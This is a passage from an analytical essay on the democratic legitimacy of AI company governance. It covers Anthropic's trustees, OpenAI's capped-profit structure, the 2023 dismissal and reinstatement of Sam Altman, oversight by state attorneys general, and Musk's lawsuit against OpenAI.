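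AI companies can plausibly claim the advantage. Amodei hopes that AI will help cure most cancers, which would benefit even people who never use Claude. The system is missing, particularly the insurance. Suppose a model gives each of 300 million people a separate one-in-a-million chance of serious injury. About 300 of them will be hurt, and an insurer can plan for that. Now suppose instead that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring all 300 million at once. The average number of victims is still 300, but if the injuries happened, no insurer could pay for them. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that after a catastrophic AI incident, even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover the harm.

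Nozick took risk more seriously than his examples about voting suggest. In the same book he allowed people to forbid an activity that was too likely to injure others, such as driving by someone who might have an epileptic seizure at the wheel, so long as they compensated the driver for the disadvantage. He didn't think this required a vote, but it means a person can hold strong views about property and still believe that those at risk, or somebody acting for them, may forbid activities that are too dangerous.

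The critics' second premise therefore works better in a weaker form: when a company exposes people to a serious risk they haven't accepted, they are owed limits set by an authority they can hold to account, such as an elected legislature or a regulator it has given the job. This is much easier to defend than the claim that everyone affected by an AI company should have a vote in it, but it also makes the argument depend heavily on whether such limits exist.

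### Boards, trustees and gaps in the law

Neither company's guardians are such an authority. At Anthropic, trustees elect a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls giving five people such power "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement might protect the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. At OpenAI, many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to oversee.

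It is also hard for outsiders to tell how well these arrangements work, because the companies are "not required to make very much public", as Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker. As public benefit corporations, both companies have a duty to consider outsiders, but outsiders cannot enforce it. State attorneys general can hold the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit to account to some extent, because it is a charity. But an attorney general answers to the voters of one state, and the job is to check that a charity keeps to its purpose, not to decide how much cyber risk the rest of the world should bear.

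Few AI laws determine whether a dangerous model goes on sale. Congress has not required commercial developers to test their models for safety, as CBS News noted in its account of the Amodei interview. Rogelberg counted 38 states with some kind of transparency or safety measure, but a rule like California's still lets the company decide whether its model is safe enough to sell.

The argument that legislative silence is itself a democratic choice is a good one for most businesses, but it is weaker for AI companies because Congress has been so undecided about them. In a free country people may do what the law doesn't forbid, so a legislature that could regulate AI companies and doesn't has, in effect, left the decision to them. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and senators didn't write national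 safety rules either. It is difficult to infer from this record that Congress gave Anthropic's trustees a mandate.

### Critics who agree on little else

People who distrust each other's politics have reached much the same conclusion, but they mean different things by it. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House's science office, think the problem starts with who defines safety. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) observed that large companies were reportedly investing in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. It argued for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it. On this view, a company could meet every threshold in its own safety framework and still leave out the harms that matter most to other people.

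Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, were more concerned with authority. In a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they argued that technology companies could make global AI governance more transparent and accountable but lacked the right kind of authority to make it democratic. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 research agenda, draws on their work to make a related point about the ethics guidelines that industry groups write. Such guidelines may be intended to have effects similar to those of a law, so however good they are, it matters what kind of body adopts them and what entitles it to do so.

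Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, blames governments as well as companies. In her 2024 book *The Tech Coup*, she argues that states have let technology firms take over work that used to be public, and have lost the knowledge and power to supervise them. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, focuses more on economic power. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* describes AI as a way for a few companies to gain more power over workers, customers and governments. A safer model from one of those companies would not address that complaint, and might even increase the company's power if a reputation for safety brought in more business.

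The consumer group Public Citizen states the charge most plainly. In testimony to Congress, J.B. Branch (2025) asked whether AI would serve the public or "powerful corporate actors insulated from public accountability". After the Hugging Face break-in, dozens of technology companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. Branch replied in Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that the break-in should end the "illusion" that voluntary initiatives can substitute for government.

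Criticism also comes from inside the companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the risk of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, though he said current models pose little danger. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going.

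No single reform would satisfy all these critics. A strict licensing law might reassure Coxon but leave AI Now worried that only the largest companies could afford a licence. LeCun already suspects that safety rules would serve Anthropic's interests. The critics can all make the charge of illegitimacy because it concerns who decides, and they can make it without saying what the right decision would be.

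### The case against democratising AI

The best-known reply is the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), which opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from development and design to deployment. He makes five objections. He argues that wider participation doesn't meet a real demand for legitimacy, that it duplicates existing governance, and that it uses up resources, which creates injustices of its own. He also argues that participants may overlook moral problems outside their concerns, and that participation is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that prompted the call.

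The point about duplication is strongest for ordinary uses of AI. If a bank uses software to reject loan applications, discrimination law and financial regulation already apply, and a public workshop on the software might add little except cost. The people who have time to attend also might not be the applicants the bank rejected. This reasoning has little bearing on a decision like OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, where existing institutions had not decided how much risk was acceptable.

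Himmelreich does not want companies to have the final say either. He would make the parts of government that carry out decisions more democratic. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* contrasts his preference for existing political institutions with more radical proposals to bring democracy inside companies. His argument is a strong objection to a worldwide vote on model releases, but a much weaker one to the more modest demand that an accountable authority set limits.

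A second reply is that AI companies democratise the technology by making it cheap and widely available. But New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* objects that democracy is about much more than access and depends on a fair and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern. A farmer in Kenya who can use the same chatbot as a banker in London has gained something valuable, but neither of them has gained any influence over what the next model will be able to do. *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* lists eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but concedes that democratising AI may have drawbacks and that people still disagree about what the phrase means.

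### Whether customers already do the job

Defenders of the companies can also argue that a business has to earn its customers' approval every day, more often than any politician has to win votes. Amodei has told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability". When 60 Minutes visited Anthropic, about 80% of its revenue came from businesses, some 300,000 of which used Claude. If an AI agent deleted a bank's accounts, the bank would presumably stop buying from the company that made it, and other customers would hear about it.

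This pressure is real, but only paying customers can exert it. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and that neither was tied to a long-term contract. Those two could reach the chief executive directly. Tech Policy Press' *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* compares ordinary consumers with an industry that has spent millions on its standing with the US government, and says that consumers have "no comparable seat at the table". People who are not customers have even less influence.

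Customers also sometimes punish companies for the wrong things. They have good reason to care whether a model follows their instructions, and much less reason to care whether it would help a stranger attack someone else's hospital. They may prefer a powerful model available today to a safer one six months from now. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things harder. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned that month, wrote that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. These pressures would probably be weaker if customers were a reliable check on danger to outsiders.

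### What the public says it wants

Polls suggest that Americans want rules for AI and are less sure who should write them. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 US adults. Asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules.

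Gallup then asked who should make the rules, and respondents could pick more than one answer. Some 54% said the US government should write rules for private companies, 53% said the companies should work together on a shared set, and only 16% wanted each company to make its own. The low support for company-specific rules is awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety frameworks are mostly rules of this kind. The results also pose a difficulty for the critics, because about half the public was content for the industry to help write the rules.

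The Pew Research Center also asked about trust in an August 2024 survey of 5,410 US adults, published the following April. Of those surveyed, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Yet 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, slightly more than the 59% who had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

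A person can think, without contradiction, that the government has the right to set the limits and that it will do the job badly, just as a voter may accept an election result and despise the winner. However, the polls covered adults in one country, and most of the people these companies' decisions affect live in others.

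## Nonprofit control and capped profits at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and relied on the charity's board to keep making money from becoming its main goal. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. Five days later, Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving.

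### A charity with a duty to humanity

In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI, then a new charity, said it wanted to advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which rule out working for "the private gain of any person".

OpenAI's directors had no shareholders to answer to and filled vacancies on the board themselves. Under the bylaws, a majority of them could remove any director without notice or a formal meeting.

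Nonprofit directors oversee the staff rather than doing the staff's work, as David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained in May 2026. He was testifying in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accused its leaders of abandoning the charitable mission. Schizer told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that the board may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was fairly standard.

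OpenAI published its Charter in 2018. According to Time, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote most of it. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits OpenAI to making sure that AGI benefits everyone. It also says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary manages another person's affairs and must put that person's interests first. A client can sue or replace a lawyer who breaks this duty, but humanity could not do either to OpenAI.

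The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and would start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI itself would estimate that chance and judge whether the project's values qualified. OpenAI has since moved away from such promises. Index.vn reports that OpenAI's April 2026 principles offer suggestions to the whole industry where the Charter made commitments for OpenAI.

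### How the profit cap worked

Large models soon cost more than donors were giving. Fortune (2019) reported that Musk, the biggest donor, reduced his commitment in early 2018 and left the board. He had pledged $1 billion but gave roughly $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Many competing labs didn't have to pay market rates for computer time because they belonged to companies with large cloud-computing businesses.

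In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership like this one, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners have a claim on the returns. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners, on these terms:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership.
- Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if that cost them their entire stake.
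- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time.
- Directors with a stake could not vote where the mission and the limited partners' interests might conflict, for instance on payouts.
- Returns to investors and employees stopped at an agreed multiple, and the nonprofit received everything above it.

The rule about conflicts had practical relevance in 2019, when the board included the investor Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was putting money into the partnership. The announcement did not state whether a stake owned by a director's foundation counted as the director's own.

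For the first investors the multiple was 100. TechCrunch illustrated it with a stake of $10 million, on which the cap would take effect only after the investor had received $1 billion. In simplified form, the money would divide like this:

| Total return on a $10 million stake | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
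| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

OpenAI needed to offer investors enough to justify a very risky investment. It also expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed them, and it wanted that surplus to benefit everyone. The cap might also restrain investors' behaviour. Someone who has already received $1 billion on a $10 million stake gains nothing if the company takes another risk to earn more. Below the cap, though, OpenAI's investors had the same reasons to want fast growth as investors in any other start-up, and very few investments return a hundred times their cost. TechCrunch reported at the time that some people feared OpenAI would end up no different from other AI start-ups.

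OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds. It needed to fall a long way, because a cap of 100 times Microsoft's eventual pledge of as much as $13 billion would have allowed a return of $1.3 trillion.

The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the profit cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compounded, a 100-fold cap would pass 200-fold in four years, and an investment below the cap that grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, when the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation.

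The cap limited how much investors could profit from OpenAI's models but did not affect who decided how to use them. If the cap had been two times the investment instead of a hundred, the same directors would have overseen the same releases. They would also have decided how the nonprofit spent its surplus, and the people it was meant to benefit would have had no vote on either matter. The terms that gave the board control restricted investors' power but gave none of it to the public.

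### The dismissal of Sam Altman

After three directors left during 2023, the board had six members. Three of them worked at OpenAI: Altman, board chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of these outsiders held equity in OpenAI. Since a majority required four votes, the outsiders could not remove Altman unless an insider joined them.

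Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, Bloomberg Government reported. He also confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying" and accusing Altman of setting executives against one another, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

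On Friday, November 17, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving. The board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. The announcement gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned from the company.

Altman negotiated with the directors over the weekend, but on Sunday night they turned him down and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer and its supplier of computing hardware, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

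By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories demanded the resignation of every director, the appointment of two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and the return of Altman and Brockman, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Taylor was a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. Microsoft had assured the staff that it had a place for all of them. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to remove Altman.

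The investors had a lot to lose. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, led an effort to reinstate Altman. Vinod Khosla, another early investor, publicly called on Shear to quit. Other backers explored legal action to force the board to reverse its decision, though investors had signed documents accepting that the mission came before their money. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that she understood one of the venture firms had helped draft the employees' letter. Employees also had money at stake, because Thrive had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal appeared to be off unless Altman returned.

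The letter also accused the directors of telling OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This position follows quite closely from the Charter, though many readers took it as proof that the board had lost touch with reality. A charity whose purpose is safe AI should be willing to close its business if the business becomes dangerous. But closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work, because most of the staff would have carried on at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board was in charge. The directors' power to dismiss a chief executive did not allow them to stop researchers from taking their knowledge elsewhere.

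On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman. Eight days later OpenAI confirmed a new three-member board of Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director who stayed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman told staff that the company had lost no employees or customers.

### The outside review

As part of the settlement, Altman agreed to an investigation. Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board's original announcement had accurately described its reasons, and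 that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had rushed, without conducting a full inquiry, warning the main stakeholders or letting Altman respond to their concerns. It found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, since a board that may dismiss a chief executive is rarely required to. Altman rejoined the board the same day, and three new directors from outside the company joined it.

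OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. Taylor said it found that the old board had acted in good faith, but outsiders couldn't check how the lawyers had weighed the evidence. The two directors who commissioned the review had joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back, which is a good reason to want to see the whole document. It doesn't make the findings wrong, though, and some of them favoured the old board.

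### What the former directors said under oath

The public learned much more in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit came to trial. Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley testified, The Mendocino Voice reported, that she had joined in 2018 believing the nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Doubts were growing about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit arm, just as she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

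This testimony complicates WilmerHale's finding that the decision was not about safety. The directors may not have objected to any particular model, but part-time directors learn about a model's dangers mainly from the people who run the company. If they can't rely on those people, they can't tell whether a release is safe. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had wrongly told colleagues that it didn't need one. Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be harmless. But he was assuming the allegation was true, and the case didn't settle whether it was, because Musk lost for suing too late.

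Murati, whom the board had chosen as Altman's temporary replacement, gave similar evidence. She complained of "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said Altman was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others.

Altman told the court that he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had said under oath that Altman misled them, he replied that he wasn't aware of their testimony but did not agree.

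The witnesses against Altman have not always agreed with one another. After dismissing him, the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but the talks quickly collapsed. In pretrial testimony, Sutskever said that his fellow directors had supported the idea much more than he had, and that Toner had suggested it. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly called his account false. Three years later, Stokel-Walker still described what happened among the directors as contested.

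### Five questions for the old board

The tests that apply to a central bank or a private foundation can also be applied to OpenAI's 2023 board. Each test needs one answer for the board's legal position and another for its actual position, because the two were so different.

| Question | In law | In November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The founders, under general charity law | The directors had no public mandate to cite when others challenged them |
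| To whom did it answer? | State attorneys general, who enforce a charity's purpose | Staff, Microsoft and the investors |
| Who could contest its decisions? | Attorneys general, and hardly anyone else | Staff threatened to leave and investors explored a lawsuit |
| What did it publish? | Tax filings, with no duty to explain a dismissal | A short statement without examples |
| Who could take its power away? | A majority of the directors, or a court | Staff and investors pushed three of the four directors who had voted against Altman off the board |

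On one reading of this record, the board was unaccountable. Four people removed the head of one of the world's most important AI companies and gave the public a single vague reason. By Grant and Keohane's standard for trustees, the directors needed to show that the dismissal was within their powers and served OpenAI's mission. WilmerHale accepted that they had the power. The directors never properly explained to the public how the dismissal served the mission, although McCauley's testimony suggests that they had a case. Their reasons went on the record only because a business rival sued.

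The directors may have had reason not to explain what Altman had done. Executives who complain about their boss in confidence expect their complaints to stay private, and publicly accusing someone of lying invites a lawsuit. But discretion is a weak excuse for telling the public almost nothing when the board claims a duty to all of humanity. It was also poor tactics, because the directors were asking 770 people to risk their jobs and savings for a reason they wouldn't disclose. The employees' letter complained about this lack of explanation.

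The other reading is that the board was accountable, but to the wrong people. Employees and Microsoft had no vote in the nonprofit, yet within five days they achieved what might have taken shareholders in an ordinary company a special meeting. Microsoft's role is still disputed. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* carried a comment that Microsoft was "instrumental" in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. OpenAI's lawyer said testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, showed that Microsoft had been "a partner".

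Altman has come close to accepting this second reading. In a podcast that came up at the trial, he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure", according to California Insider. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, he clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is legally correct, but it hardly describes a free choice.

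It is hard to tell how much the signatures of 97% of the workforce reflected support for Altman. Microsoft's offer had made it much less risky for employees to threaten to leave, and the share sale gave them a financial reason to want him back. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter and both later testified to his dishonesty. Sutskever said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. A defender of the outcome could respond that 97% is a larger majority than politicians usually win, and that employees knew Altman and the company far better than three outside directors did and had their jobs at stake. But even if every other signature expressed sincere support for Altman, the staff were not the public that OpenAI had promised to serve in its Charter, and the people most exposed to a dangerous model had no similar way to influence the outcome.

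Both readings are partly right, but OpenAI's dependence on staff and capital seems to explain more. The directors could have published Sutskever's entire memo and still faced investors who wanted their money back and employees with another job waiting. Better preparation might have saved them, since WilmerHale found that they acted hastily and without warning the people whose support they would need. But OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's computers and its own researchers more than Microsoft or the researchers needed the board.

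The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, quoted by Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, argues that the directors put investors at risk and achieved "the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". They thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe OpenAI, but he outlasted them there. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in 2024. Fried's conclusion that safety suffered overall is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody knows what the company would have done if the board had not acted against Altman.

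The two readings also call for different remedies. If secrecy was the main fault, rules requiring a hearing and published reasons would do much to fix it. If the board fell because it depended on people it couldn't command, it needed the backing of someone with public authority. The Bank of England can defend an unpopular decision by citing an Act of Parliament, but OpenAI's directors could cite only a charter that OpenAI had written for itself. The accounts of those five days of negotiation mention no public official taking part.

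## Charity law and the attorneys general

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, the charity was already under the legal authority of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Charity law let these officials hold OpenAI to its mission on the public's behalf, though they did not run it. They used that authority two years later, when OpenAI tried to end the nonprofit's control of the business.

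### Who can hold a charity to its purpose

The law requires a charity's directors to use its assets for the purpose stated in its founding documents. Suppose a charity for blind children sells its building to its chairman at half the market price. The children lose, but they own no shares and may never hear about the sale. State law therefore gives the attorney general the job of suing for them.

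California's attorney general has primary responsibility for making charities follow their articles of incorporation and for protecting their assets. This includes charities from other states that do business in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. For OpenAI these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Each state's voters elect its attorney general, so about a million Delaware residents choose who legally represents the world's eight billion people.

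This authority has limits. An attorney general who thought GPT-6 Astra too dangerous to release would have to show that the directors had betrayed OpenAI's mission or neglected their duties, not just that another board might have been more careful.

### The plan that OpenAI abandoned

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the nonprofit's oversight. The nonprofit would keep shares and fund charitable work. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review on October 9 in response to news of the idea, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating.

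The plan gave the attorneys general a strong legal basis to intervene. The nonprofit controlled one of the world's most valuable companies and had a claim on all profits above the investors' caps. If it gave these up for too little, investors would gain at the charity's expense. Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the terms.

Campaigners wanted different things from the attorneys general. Public Citizen's *California AG Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status* was an early request for an inquiry. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. According to San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, one member valued these assets at more than $300 billion and argued that Bonta could make OpenAI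 transfer them to other nonprofits. The Not For Private Gain letter asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge.

These requests conflicted. A transfer would have created very rich independent charities with no say over AI models. Keeping the nonprofit in charge would preserve that say, but leave it with the same directors who had proposed to give it up.

OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on May 15 in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), accusing the coalition of "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus. By then, OpenAI had already announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta for that decision. Officials have an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI also said at the time that it had decided after talks with both offices and with civic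 leaders.

The pending review also gave the attorneys general influence over other matters. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI's board about chatbots' inappropriate conversations with children and reports linking such conversations to suicides. They reminded the directors that the restructuring "is subject to review", as Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter* recounts. OpenAI needed their cooperation, so it had good reason to listen even where no AI law required it to act.

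OpenAI signed its agreement with California on October 27, 2025, and completed the restructuring the next day. Jennings issued a formal statement that she did not object, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

### The terms of October 2025

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Its control doesn't depend on the size of that stake. A separate class of shares, Class N, gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, along with the power to remove them. The Delaware and California documents contain these main terms:

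| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board may choose to give up its Class N shares |
| Safety and security | Company directors consider only the mission, never shareholders' returns | The directors interpret the mission |
| Releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The committee decides when to use this power |
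| Separate boards | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | All the others may sit on both |
| Notice to California | The Foundation gives 21 days' warning before it consents to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters move | The warning gives the attorney general time to object but no veto |
| Meetings with California | Senior company staff are available every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year | The attorney general has no seat on either board |

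Jennings also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. The company must publish a progress report on its mission at least once a year, which improves on the ordinary Delaware rule that only shareholders receive such reports.

The rule on safety decisions replaces the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. In deciding whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's directors had to disregard the lost revenue, which directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could have weighed against the danger.

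OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and directors could defend almost any release on that ground. They could say that doctors need the model now, or that a delay would help a less careful rival. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, complains that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement. The Delaware Department of Justice still describes the mission as including "safe development". Either way, the mission doesn't specify how much danger a given benefit would justify.

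The committee can halt a release even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so the company can't avoid a halt by setting lenient thresholds. A contract must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The attorneys general secured an internal check that goes beyond the Preparedness Framework, though they can't order the committee to use it.

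The overlap between the boards weakens these protections. Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, are not on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Christiano joined on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, finance executives who joined in July, sit on both boards and therefore supervise themselves. The agreement's remedy is yearly training on their separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

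Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman might count as an attempt, but its reversal within days supports Weissman's view. Some overlap between the nonprofit and company boards has some merit, because directors who attend company meetings learn things that an outside board might miss, and missing such things was a serious problem in 2023. But this doesn't explain why nine of the 11 directors need to sit on both boards.

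### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose himself. His 2024 lawsuit claimed that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" that he had helped to fund. He asked the court to order the repayment of more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

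On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he had grasped the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jury found that he knew about the conduct he sued over as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once.

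The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, had testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm and that it had created value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An appeal against OpenAI had reached that court by July, but it came from Musk's company xAI and concerned trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

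Musk's case left open how far a donor can go in enforcing a charity's purpose. He could at least argue that his gifts came with conditions. An ordinary ChatGPT user could not argue that, and neither could a hospital whose records an intruder had stolen with the help of AI. The law has good reason to restrict private enforcement, since otherwise anyone with a grudge could sue a charity, and Musk himself ran a competitor. But the restriction leaves the public dependent on whether an attorney general chooses to act.

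Early in 2025, Bonta asked the federal judge to remove him from Musk's lawsuit, in which Musk had named him as a party, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He relied partly on the Eleventh Amendment, which generally protects states from private lawsuits in federal court. He had his own investigation and could pursue it independently of Musk's case. California also gives its attorney general ten years to bring many charity cases, so Musk's missed deadline did not determine whether the state could still sue.

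The trial revealed evidence that had not become public through the attorneys general's negotiations. The *OpenAI Report Card* uses it to list OpenAI's dealings with companies in which OpenAI's leaders had a personal interest. For example, about two months after the California agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Such a contract can be lawful if the people with a conflict of interest disclose it and stay out of the decision, but examining such transactions is part of charity regulators' job.

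### Elected officials and a private agreement

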